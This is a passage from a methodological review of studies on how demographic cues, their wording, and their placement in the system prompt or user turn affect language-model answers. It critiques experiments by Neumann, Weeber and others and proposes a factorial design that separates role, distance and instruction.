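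Three of the question pairs that Moore analysed also seem to be in Kang's audit, so we can compare the direction of the order effects in people and in the model. The table shows how many percentage points each answer changed when the question came second instead of first. The human figures for Clinton and Gore include everyone Gallup asked, but those for the other two pairs leave out people who gave neither of the two main answers. The model figures are averages over both ways of assigning letters to the answers.

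| Question pair | People | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore: honest and trustworthy? | +7 and −8 | −28 and +46 |
| Gingrich and Dole: honest and trustworthy? | −7 and +2 | +48 and +50 |
| Do many white people dislike black people, and the reverse? | +12 and +10 | −22 and +19 |

Only two of the model's six changes go in the same direction as the human changes, when guessing would match three on average. This assumes that Kang lists Clinton before Gore; if the order is reversed, four match, which is still unremarkable. People's ratings of Gingrich and Dole moved apart in opposite directions, whereas both of the model's ratings rose by about half the scale. The model's answers about racial hostility moved in opposite directions, although both human answers moved the same way.

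The model's changes are also much larger, between 19 and 50 points compared with two to 12 for people. Saturation is probably the reason, since an answer that reverses completely under one assignment of letters and stays the same under the other averages to a 50-point change. The human results also don't predict which pair changes most in the model. Gingrich and Dole had the smallest combined change among people and the largest in the model. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Cai and colleagues' housing experiment also found a large order effect in a model and almost none in people.

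The effect of swapping the answer letters is the strongest evidence against a shared mechanism. A question about Blair should bring the same information to mind whether "yes" is option A or option B, and conversational norms apply equally to both versions. In Kang's questions about racial hostility, nearly all of the order effect came from one assignment of letters. The preference for certain letters could be masking a human-like influence, but this experiment can't separate the two.

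Experiments with demographic cues can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether prayer helps sick people recover, and it gives "no" a probability of about 99.9% whether the user's religion is in the system prompt or the user turn. The placement effect *D* will be practically zero, even if the cue shifts the model's log-odds twice as much in one position as in the other. If the developer makes the probabilities available, researchers can detect that difference by comparing log-odds. Otherwise, they can let the model reply at length, because its tone or examples can become slightly more religious even if its conclusion stays the same.

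## Experiments that move a demographic cue between system prompt and user turn

Neumann and colleagues ran the best-known test of placement. They told six commercial models from 2024 who the user was, in either the system prompt or the user turn, and let them describe demographic groups at length. In five of the six models, the user's identity affected the tone of the descriptions more when it was given in the system prompt. A later, larger experiment found the opposite, most likely because Neumann and colleagues included an instruction in only one of the two placements.

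### Fifty audiences for every description

The experiment used the flagship model and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neumann and colleagues chose 50 groups, mostly from categories that European data protection law treats as sensitive: race and ethnicity, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, and sex life and orientation. Each model wrote a 200-word description of each group for each of 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions for each way of presenting the cue.

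The experiment had five conditions. One had no demographic cue. Two stated the user's identity, one in the system prompt and one in the user turn. The other two hinted at it in those same places through the user's tastes, habits and values. For a Christian, for example, the hints were a liking for choir performances, volunteering in church-led services and celebrating Christmas.

A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was. Write *s*(*i*, *j*) for the score of the description of group *j* written for audience *i*. The bias for group *j* is the largest score that any audience received minus the smallest:

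*B*(*j*) = max*ᵢ* *s*(*i*, *j*) − min*ᵢ* *s*(*i*, *j*)

If scores for descriptions of centrists ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 across the 50 audiences, the bias for centrists would be 0.45. Neumann and colleagues averaged this bias over the 50 described groups for each placement, then subtracted the user-turn average from the system-prompt average. A positive difference means that tone varied more between audiences when the cue was in the system prompt.

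| Model | Explicit cue | Implicit cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.003 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | below zero |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | 0.109 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | −0.041 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 | 0.042 |

With explicit cues, each company's flagship model had a larger difference than its cheaper model. The difference also varied by company, and it was larger for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, than for the flagships GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results were less consistent with implicit cues, and GPT-4o's difference changed sign.

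When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often lack courage and conviction. For a socialist, it wrote that centrists help preserve economic inequality. When the same two users identified themselves in the user turn, both got a neutral paragraph about people who take ideas from left and right.

### One extra sentence

In the explicit system condition, the system prompt contained "You are talking to" followed by the identity and an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". In the user condition, the user message began with "I am" and the identity, and the system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant". Moving the cue from the user message to the system prompt therefore also added an instruction, changed the grammatical person and removed the line about being helpful.

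The instruction alone could produce most of what Neumann and colleagues found. A model told to stay true to a nationalist identity would probably describe centrists as a nationalist might, and would be much less likely to do so if the prompt only mentioned that the user is a nationalist. The implicit system condition contained the same instruction, so it has the same problem. The instruction could also explain the larger differences in flagship models if those models follow instructions more closely.

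The wording "stays true to the nature of this identity" may also explain why some models wrote as if they shared the user's identity, since it doesn't make clear whose voice the model should use. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in an imitation of Black American speech when the system prompt said that the user was Black, but it answered in standard English when the user stated the same identity in the user turn. Neumann and colleagues did not count how often models took on the user's identity, so it's hard to tell how much such replies contributed to the averages.

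None of this proves that the instruction caused the result, because the researchers didn't test removing it from the system prompt or adding it to the user turn.

### What a range can and cannot measure

The measure of bias is also a problem because it is a range, which depends only on the highest and lowest of the 50 audiences' scores and can be large by chance. If the 50 scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected range would be about 4.5 standard deviations, even though the audiences don't truly differ. Averaging the range over the 50 described groups makes the estimate steadier but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

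Subtracting one average from the other cancels chance variation only if that variation is the same in both placements. Suppose, hypothetically, that identity had no effect in either placement, but irrelevant details of wording moved the scores with a standard deviation of 0.02 when the cue was in the user turn and 0.05 when it was in the system prompt. The expected ranges would be 0.09 and 0.225. Their difference, 0.135, is slightly larger than GPT-4o's 0.127. An instruction that encourages more opinionated writing could plausibly make the scores less stable.

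Neumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in how a model picks its words. The model remains sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the prompts for the 50 audiences necessarily differ. The error bars in their charts show how much the results varied between groups, not how precise the averages are. Testing 50 irrelevant audiences, such as people who own bicycles or live near a river, would have shown how large the range of results is when identity doesn't matter.

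A range also doesn't measure direction. It grows by the same amount whether a Christian gets a warmer or a colder description of heterosexual people than everyone else does. If moving the cue to the system prompt made every description more negative by 0.2, the range would not change. The range therefore can't support Neumann and colleagues' conclusion that cues in system prompts led to more negative descriptions.

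Their charts of the individual scores are better evidence. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores depended mainly on the audience when the cue was in the system prompt and mainly on the group being described when it was in the user turn. Random variation would not make the same audience receive negative descriptions of one group after another, so the audience effect in that model was almost certainly real. It is unclear whether the effect came from the system prompt or from the instruction.

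### Who gets the transplant

In a second experiment, Neumann and colleagues asked the models to rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as loan applications, evacuations and organ transplants. Each case raised one attribute above an ordinary default. In the transplant scenario, these attributes were urgency of need, quality of the organ match, time spent waiting and lack of support after the operation.

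They compared rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Four cases form six pairs, so without ties, *τ* is the number of pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by six. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user turn did. Only B and C changed places, so *τ* is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

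Placing explicit cues in the system prompt moved rankings further from the no-cue ranking than placing them in the user turn did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. With implicit cues, the pattern reversed in the larger models. These comparisons are biased towards finding a larger effect for the system prompt because the system condition changed more of the text. It added a cue and an instruction and removed the line about being a helpful assistant, while the user condition only added one sentence to the no-cue prompt.

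The two placements also gave different rankings in every model, with an average *τ* below 1, but a single reversed pair in one comparison is enough to bring the average below 1. The four cases were close by design, so many changes of wording might have reversed a pair. Neumann and colleagues didn't measure how often a neutral rewording would do this.

A changed ranking also doesn't show that any group was disadvantaged, for instance that Black patients would receive fewer organs. The cases had no demographic characteristics, and the only identity in the prompt was that of the person asking for help with the decision. The result still matters if advice should not depend on who asks for it.

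### A larger experiment with the opposite result

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the cue's placement. The study tested seven models, six of them open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on 1,666 questions. The questions covered, among other things, whether to go to an emergency room, what salary to request, whether a medical claim was true and who was at fault in a personal dispute. The full experiment, which also tested other kinds of cue such as names and past conversations, produced about 10.5 million replies.

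Their cues stated the user's gender, race or age without telling the model what to do with that information. Each placement had five wordings. Both placements used "You are talking to a {} person", and the other four wordings were close counterparts, such as "The user is" in the system prompt and "I am" in the user turn.

Explicit cues had more influence in the user turn than in the system prompt. The researchers looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and a demographic characteristic. Their pairwise comparisons show such differences in 19 combinations with explicit cues in the user turn (the paper's text gives 20) and in 10 with the cues in the system prompt. Names had much less influence, but they also produced significant differences more often in the user turn (four combinations) than in the system prompt (one).

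| Outcome | Groups compared | Gap, system prompt | Gap, user turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to seek medical attention | 55 and over, above 18–34 | 10.5 points | 13.1 points |
| Advised to seek medical attention | Black, above White | 5.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Told they qualify for benefits | Non-binary, above male | 2.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Given the liberal answer on politics | Non-binary, above male | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
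| Recommended salary | 55 and over, above 18–34 | $5,286 | $7,849 |

Across all tasks, 23 gaps between pairs of groups were significant when the cue was in the system prompt. All 23 went in the same direction and were larger when the cue was in the user turn, typically by about half. Several gaps involve the same groups and questions, so they are not 23 independent tests. But choosing gaps that were significant with the cue in the system prompt should favour larger gaps there, which makes the result more convincing.

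Weeber and colleagues point out that their finding contradicts that of Neumann and colleagues. The two experiments have only one model in common, the same version of GPT-4o-mini. The contradiction is weaker for that model because it was the only one for which Neumann and colleagues found practically no difference with explicit cues.

The type of answer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Most of the later experiment's questions asked for a yes, a no or a number, but one task asked for longer writing on political issues. The gaps between Black users and the other racial groups in that task were also at least twice as large with the cue in the user turn. The choice of identities may have contributed, since Neumann and colleagues included political and religious groups, whose members have recognisable opinions that a model can adopt, while Weeber and colleagues used only age, gender and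 race. But the instruction is the more obvious difference, because it tells the model to use the cue.

Weeber and colleagues didn't isolate the role marker either. When the cue was in the user turn, the question came directly after it in the same message, but when the cue was in the system prompt, the question came in a separate message. Most of the five cue wordings also changed from third to first person between placements. The published results combine all five, so they don't show separate results for the one wording that was identical in both placements.

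### How the predictions fare

Accessibility predicts that a cue will have more effect when it is closer to the question. Weeber and colleagues found this pattern, but Neumann and colleagues found the opposite when an instruction came between the cue and the question. Neither is a strong test, because the system prompt and the question were only a few sentences apart. Neither experiment used a longer conversation, so the prediction that the difference in effect between the two placements grows with conversation length remains untested.

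The norm of relevance leads to the same prediction, and Weeber and colleagues suggest both position and what the user seems to want as explanations for their result. Their data can't separate the two explanations because the cue was always both volunteered and nearby.

A further prediction is that a cue will affect only related topics. The medical claims are a reasonable test because their truth doesn't depend on who asks. Differences between groups were small, at most 1.5 percentage points with an explicit cue in the user turn. But stating any identity in the user turn made the models less accurate than they were without a cue. The prediction therefore held for the differences between groups but not for the effect of mentioning a group at all. Any extra sentence might have lowered accuracy, and the experiment didn't include an irrelevant sentence for comparison.

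The given-new contract predicts a smaller effect in the user turn only when the answer would repeat the cue, so it fits Neumann and colleagues' result less well than it first appears. An answer might repeat the cue when it describes Christians to a Christian, but not when it describes centrists to a Christian. Only 50 of the 2,500 descriptions in each condition were about the user's own group. In the other 2,450, a cooperative speaker would have no repetition to avoid, so the overall result is not evidence of discounting. Comparing the 50 with the rest would be a fairer test, but Neumann and colleagues didn't report that comparison.

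Neither experiment tests the prediction about ambiguous questions, because writing tasks and yes-or-no questions differ in subject, length and scoring as well as in ambiguity.

### The same words under a different marker

No one appears to have repeated Neumann and colleagues' experiment on models from 2026. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that user identity still affects the answers of recent systems. It randomly assigned political identities to users in 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five kept the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism. A placement experiment on those two subjects would probably find no effect in most systems, even if the role marker has a large effect on other subjects.

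Newer placement experiments have used instructions instead of demographic cues, which makes it easier to keep the wording fixed. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules for writing a short essay, placing the same rules in either the system prompt or the user turn. With 160 rules, moving them to the user turn raised the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. The move helped one Qwen model, slightly hurt another and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. If demographic cues behave similarly, an average over several models could hide large placement effects in opposite directions. Distance from the task may also have contributed, since rules in the user turn were in the same message as the task.

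Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated role from position in *Position, Role or Label?*. They note that earlier studies, including Neumann and colleagues', often changed both together. They gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two styles for naming the fields in a file. The operator's instruction appeared either in a real system message or in a user message, with a label attributing it to the operator. Its wording was the same in both conditions, and it could come first in either.

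In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, models followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was in the real system message. This was true of every model, with and without extended reasoning where both were available, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. If the system prompt's authority explained Neumann and colleagues' result, we would expect the reverse. But a demographic cue such as "The user is a Christian" doesn't conflict with anything, so the result may not apply to it.

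Message boundaries also mattered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%. An experiment that puts a cue in the same message as the question in one condition and in a separate message in the other can therefore create a difference unrelated to roles.

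### A design that separates role, distance and instruction

A cleaner experiment would vary three things independently: the role marker on the cue (system or user), its distance from the question (near or far), and whether an instruction accompanies it. This 2 × 2 × 2 factorial design has eight conditions. In each, the message with the cue would contain only the cue, any instruction, and some neutral text, and the question would follow in a separate user message.

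The cue's message would stay first because the chat template for Qwen 3.5, one of the families that Laddha and colleagues tested, rejects a system message anywhere else. Researchers could still vary the distance between the cue and the question by putting a few paragraphs of neutral text before the cue in the near version and after it in the far version, which would keep the prompt's length the same. This also moves the cue within its message, so a stricter version would separately vary the number of unrelated exchanges before the question. Some templates may not allow two user messages in a row, and models that use them would need a different layout.

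The cue needs wording that makes sense in both the system prompt and the user turn. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) put notes such as "[MEMORY: User is a Black male]" in the user's message. Such a note would be just as natural in a system prompt, and it makes clear that the identity is the user's. That matters because *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that system prompts that give the model itself an ideological persona substantially change its political stance. The experiment also needs more than one wording, because an effect could be specific to a single wording.

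The instruction also has to make sense for every cue. "Take this into account when you answer" would work for both a religion and an irrelevant fact, but "stay true to this identity" would not work for the irrelevant fact.

Each of the eight combinations needs its own comparison prompt, in which a neutral fact replaces the demographic one and everything else stays the same. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to people in distress, similarly used "student" and "teacher" to separate the effect of a particular identity from the effect of disclosing anything personal. Rewording the neutral fact several times would show how much the replies vary with wording alone. Before seeing any results, the experimenters would also have to choose a measure that can rise or fall, such as the share of replies that use religious language.

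Suppose the cue is that the user is Christian. The outcome is the percentage-point increase in the share of replies with religious language, compared with when a neutral fact is in the same place.

| Role marker and distance | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| System, near | 10 | 34 |
| System, far | 6 | 30 |
| User, near | 14 | 34 |
| User, far | 10 | 30 |

The main effect of each factor is the average of the four cells with one option minus the average of the four cells with the other:

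- **Role:** the system cells average 20 and the user cells average 22, so the system marker lowers the effect by 2 points.
- **Distance:** the near cells average 23 and the far cells average 19, so being near adds 4 points.
- **Instruction:** the cells with it average 32 and the cells without it average 10, so it adds 22 points.

A researcher might run only two of the eight combinations, comparing a distant cue with an instruction in the system prompt (30) to a nearby cue without one in the user turn (14). The system prompt would appear to add 16 points, but starting from 14, the instruction adds 20, the greater distance subtracts 4, and the change of marker adds nothing. Another researcher might leave out the instruction and compare a distant cue in the system prompt (6) with a nearby one in the user turn (14). The system prompt would then appear to subtract 8 points, with distance and the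 marker each accounting for 4.

The same hypothetical model has produced one result like Neumann and colleagues' and another like Weeber and colleagues'. The two real experiments may therefore not conflict, but testing this explanation would require an experiment with all the combinations.

The main effect of role also obscures an interaction with the instruction. Without the instruction, the system marker lowers the effect by 4 points at either distance. With the instruction, it makes no difference, so the average of 2 points describes neither case. In a real experiment, a system marker that mattered only when an instruction was present would suggest that the model gives developers' instructions more weight. If user cues had a larger effect only without an instruction, the norm of relevance would be a more natural explanation, since an explicit instruction leaves less need to guess whether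 the cue matters.

Whether an experiment could detect a role effect of 2 points depends on the noise baseline. Suppose that rewording a neutral fact shifts each cell independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one wording per cell, the standard error of a main effect would be 3 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 2.1 points, so an apparent effect of 2 points could easily be noise. With ten wordings per cell, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points, and the same effect would be nearly three times its standard error.

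## How much depends on the wording and source of the cue

Neumann et al. and Weeber et al. both reworded the demographic cue when they moved it between the system prompt and the user turn. If rewording alone can change a model's replies as much as moving the cue does, we can learn little about placement from either experiment.

Rewording a cue can also change how much information it gives the model. "I am Black" and "I identify as Black" state the same fact, so swapping them tests wording alone, but a name such as Tyrone only suggests that fact.

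### Six ways to tell a model who is asking

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues that described the user, not the model. Two stated the user's age, gender or race, one in the system prompt and one in the user turn. Two more gave a name in those same places. The researchers chose names from North Carolina's voter register that strongly suggested a particular group, and used unisex names for non-binary users. The last two put past conversations before the question as earlier turns, one using conversations with real people and the other using conversations generated by language models.

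Names and explicit statements each appeared in both places, so their results can be used to compare the effects of cue type and placement. The table gives the number of combinations of task and demographic characteristic, out of 24, in which the groups got significantly different answers. For statements in the user turn, it uses the total of 20 from the paper's text rather than the 19 in its pairwise comparisons.

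| Type of cue | System prompt | User turn |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 4 |
| Explicit statement | 10 | 20 |

Replacing a name with a statement adds nine combinations in the system prompt and 16 in the user turn. Moving the cue from the system prompt to the user turn adds three for names and ten for statements. By this count, the type of cue mattered about twice as much as its placement. A researcher who compared a name in the system prompt with a statement in the user turn would see the count rise from 1 to 20 and might attribute the whole increase to placement.

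The comparison is rough because a gap that barely reaches significance counts as much as a very large one. The placement figures also reflect some changes in wording. Past conversations had no system-prompt version, so the effects of placement and cue type can't be separated for them at all.

The experiment also shows how much adding any demographic cue can change the replies. In one task, models judged who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit and were scored on how often they agreed with Reddit users. Adding a demographic cue lowered this score by as much as seven percentage points. This drop is larger than many of the differences between placements, but the placement comparison measured the gap between groups. A cue can lower the score for every group without changing that gap.

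### Why similar results can support different conclusions

The results for the six cues correlated strongly with each other, at .91 to .96. Different models given the same questions agreed less, with correlations of .68 to .88. It seems that researchers could use any of the cues and reach much the same conclusion.

Other cues often failed to reproduce the results of conversations with real people. Those conversations produced significant differences between groups in nine of the 24 combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same set of differences in only two of those nine. In 12 of the other 15 combinations, at least one other cue produced a difference where the real conversations had not. The direction of a difference could also change with the cue. On the Reddit disputes, past conversations often led to higher accuracy for Black users than for White users, while explicit statements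 had the opposite effect.

The correlations are high mainly because the questions differ so much. With almost any cue, a model is more likely to recommend a doctor for chest pain than for a mild cold. Suppose the share of "yes" answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Suppose also that one cue has no effect, while another raises the share by five points for Black users and leaves it unchanged for an equal number of White users. The results for the two cues would correlate at about .997, even though only the second creates a gap between the groups.

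Manuel Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* by first subtracting the model's answer to the same question without a cue. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models on requests for medical, legal and salary advice, using names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as cues. The effects of different types of cue for users of the same race correlated at only about .66, while the effects of the same type of cue for Black and White users correlated at about .98. The answers therefore depended more on how the prompt conveyed a user's race than on which race it conveyed.

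Part of that .98 may come from text that both groups' cues shared. If any bracketed note, whatever it contains, makes a model answer more cautiously, the effects for Black and White users will look alike. This is another reason to compare each demographic cue with a neutral fact in the same format.

In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced opposite results about which racial group did better, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit that used a single cue would have found a racial gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time, and a gender gap in the opposite direction 22.6% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, especially since three of the cues were lists of names that produced nearly identical results. The cues were never in the system prompt, so placement caused none of these differences.

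Some of the variation came from how much the cues revealed. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time from a name, and less than 2% of the time from a past conversation. But OLMo-2, one of the open models, showed the largest dialect-related gaps of the three models even though it never inferred from African American English that a user was Black. The style of a cue can apparently change a model's advice even if the model doesn't identify the user's race when asked.

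### Playing a person instead of talking to one

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Marlene Lutz and colleagues studied prompts that ask a model to speak as someone from a demographic group, so their results may not apply to how a model treats a user. They combined the direct, third-person and interview formats with three ways of conveying demographics: a name ("Ms. Garcia"), a description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"). They wrote two versions of each of the nine combinations and tested them on five open models.

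The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups, formed by combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders. The researchers then looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. These included "salsa" for Hispanic men and "yoga" for White women. Self-descriptions of non-binary people generally had the most marked words and varied the least, while those of men were among the most varied.

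Names and the interview format reduced the number of marked words in all five models. The format also affected how often models switched languages, though not always in the same direction. Every prompt was in English, but when OLMo-2-32B was asked in the third-person prompt to "think of" someone explicitly described as Hispanic, a language classifier judged 98.8% of its self-descriptions to be in another language. When the same information came from an interview, the figure was zero. Llama-3.1-8B, however, switched languages more often after an interview (12.6%) than after the third-person prompt (2.8%).

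Simple rewording had much less effect than the interview format on the one measure for which Lutz and colleagues report both. This measure is the standard deviation of marked-word counts across groups, which shows how unevenly the words were spread. The interview format lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0 compared with a direct role prompt, depending on the model. Switching to the second version of the wording changed it by 0.2 to 1.0, never significantly. This is mildly reassuring for placement studies that only paraphrase their cues, but a new wording could move marked words from one group to another without changing the standard deviation.

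Using the third person instead of addressing the model as "you" also made no significant difference to that measure. But grammatical person usually changes along with placement, and it could still explain some placement effects because it affected how often a model switched languages. With explicit descriptions of Hispanic people, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 13.3% of its self-descriptions in another language after a direct prompt and 74.2% after a third-person one.

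The interview format is the closest of these prompts to a real questionnaire. Demographic information appears in the answers to earlier questions, as it does when a survey puts demographic questions first, and the model then answers the next question as the same person. The other formats tell the model whom to be. On survey questions, the interview format also brought the best-performing model closer to real Americans' answer distributions, reducing the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers.

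The resemblance is still limited. The researchers, not the model, wrote the demographic answers, and they put the whole interview in one user message. The demographic questions never came last, so the experiment can't measure a question-order effect. It can't measure a placement effect either, because the persona was always in the user message. Lutz and colleagues expect that a system prompt would make models less likely to drop the persona and answer as an AI assistant, but they left that test for later work.

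The format could also help with audience prompts, because a short form such as "Question: What is your religion? User's answer: Christian" would make sense unchanged in either the system prompt or the user turn.

### Which facts about a person matter

Most recent studies that test which personal details influence a model's answers also use role prompts. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 artificial respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini received each participant's attributes and answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered. On a common scale, the attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. People with the same profile often disagree, whereas a model tends to give the answer it has learned to treat as typical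 of that profile.

Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven-tenths in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question usually had the most influence. This matches the prediction from survey theory that context effects stay within related topics, but a model could also show this pattern simply because it had learned which facts go together.

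When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential attribute, the second most influential became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions. The effect of moving a religion cue may therefore depend on whether the prompt also mentions the user's values. If the model can already infer the person's likely answer from those values, religion adds less information in either position.

Political labels seem to have especially large effects on answers to political questions. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested eight attributes separately against an American election survey and found that only ideology and party made a substantial difference. The effects of the other six were about ten times smaller. This somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that political identities contributed to the large differences Neumann and colleagues found.

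The choice of questions also matters. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two open models personas with eight attributes and asked 31 questions from the World Values Survey. Overall, the personas did not clearly bring the answers closer to those of real Americans. They hardly changed the answers to most questions but greatly changed the answers to a few. A placement experiment that used only questions the personas hardly affected would find almost no persona effect to compare between placements.

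Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. They also note that studies agree on very little about how and where to present persona information.

### New questions and new wording

An auditor can't test every question, so it matters whether an effect measured on some questions predicts the answers to others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 attributes in role prompts for small open models. For each attribute, it compared two prompts that differed only in that attribute, such as high versus low risk tolerance, and measured the change in the log-odds of one answer over another.

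They first looked at how training had changed these effects, by comparing seven trained models with their earlier base versions. The simplest possibility is that training multiplies every effect by the same number, which they wrote as

*ŷ* = *gx*

where *x* is an attribute's effect in the base model, *ŷ* is the predicted effect after training and *g* is the multiplier. They then allowed *g* to differ between attributes and types of task. They estimated these multipliers from 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new ones.

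Separate multipliers predicted the new effects slightly better than a single one in six of the seven pairs of models, but the improvement was significant in only two. In OLMo-3, where the evidence was strongest, the typical prediction error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds. Training had strengthened most attribute effects in that model but weakened the effect of gender. So persona effects carry over to new questions to some extent, and they don't all grow or shrink together.

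The measurements carry over less well to new wording. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, including the perspective from which the model answered. In all six trained models they tested this way, re-estimating the relationship from the new wording predicted the effects significantly better than reusing the old measurements unchanged. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old multipliers for how training had changed each attribute's effect were still useful in four of six pairs.

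The multipliers estimated from the old and new wordings had correlations of .97 to .99, but mostly because of their shared average. Once the researchers subtracted that average, the correlations fell to between .15 and .63. As with Weeber and colleagues' cues, a high correlation hid differences an auditor would care about.

Moving a cue usually changes its wording and perspective, so an auditor who knows how strongly a model reacts to age, religion and gender in one place should not assume the same ranking in the other. But none of these tests moved a persona between message roles, so they don't show how much of the change would come from the role marker. More generally, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that different defensible ways of setting up simulated respondents could produce very different estimates of even simple effects.

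### The order of facts and questions

There is little direct evidence on whether the order in which a system prompt lists a user's age, religion and job matters. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, shuffled the attributes for each artificial respondent to keep their order from biasing the results. This is a sensible precaution, but it averages over any order effect instead of measuring it. Suchecki and Florès kept the order fixed, so they didn't measure it either.

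In the closest test, *On Psychology of AI* (2025) asked three models to rate job candidates who had the same positive and negative personality traits listed in a different order. Many pairs of candidates got equal ratings. When the ratings differed, all three models tended to prefer the candidate whose negative traits were listed before the positive ones. The models preferred that candidate in 23%, 59% and 17.5% of pairs, and the other candidate in 9.5%, 1.5% and 5%.

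The psychologist Solomon Asch found the reverse in people in 1946, when participants formed a better impression of someone whose positive traits came first. The models' preference for recent information fits the prediction that a nearer cue has more influence. Still, "kind" and "stubborn" have opposite effects on a rating, while "Christian" and "retired" may be unrelated, so the result is weak evidence about the order of two demographic facts.

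*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested the order of the questions instead. Gemini answered a 36-item media questionnaire as 1,141 Korean personas, three times in the original order and once in a random order for each persona. The repeated runs measured how much the answers varied by chance. Random order raised average scores on the five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. In a separate experiment, changing the wording also affected the answers, but the researchers did not rank the two effects because the questionnaires differed in other ways. Placement studies face the same difficulty when one effect is measured in salary dollars and another in marked words, because both effects can be real and we still can't tell which change to the prompt mattered more.

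### Names, memory and past conversations in products

Chatbot users seldom start a request by stating their race or age. A product is more likely to infer these things from a name, earlier messages or saved notes. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT saves memories when users ask it to and also automatically saves details that may be useful later. An outside tester therefore can't assume that a new account behaves like one that has been used for a year.

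Adding a user profile to memory can affect answers even when it shouldn't. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), doing so significantly changed scores on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found much smaller effects from a single line about identity. It measured how often replies left out information the user needed to make a decision. The researchers predicted that notes such as "left school at 15" or "has dyslexia" would raise this rate by at least ten percentage points in Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest increase was eight points, when Gemini's memory listed English as the user's second language. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

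In that experiment, saved preferences and the length of the memory both mattered much more than identity. With no saved notes, Gemini left out important information in 16% of replies. Eighteen ordinary notes raised this to 40%, and hiding a preference among them raised it to 63%. Comparing that last figure only with the empty memory would attribute all 47 points of the increase to the preference, although 24 of them came from the ordinary notes. A study that compares a long profile in the system prompt with a single sentence in the user turn could similarly attribute an effect of length to placement.

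Researchers can avoid artificial profiles by recruiting people who already use a product. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had people paste 13 questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts with memory turned on. This method shows how the products respond to real users, but not where the saved information sits in the prompt. In OpenAI's study of names, Eloundou and colleagues knew the placement, but they compared only two kinds of system-level text.

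### Text that the auditor didn't write

Outsiders who use a programming interface have more control than ordinary users because they can write both the system prompt and the user's message, but they still may not know exactly what the model receives. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, scanned 75 endpoints (hosted versions of open models) on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models hosted by many companies. They found that 44% of the endpoints departed from the model's official chat template.

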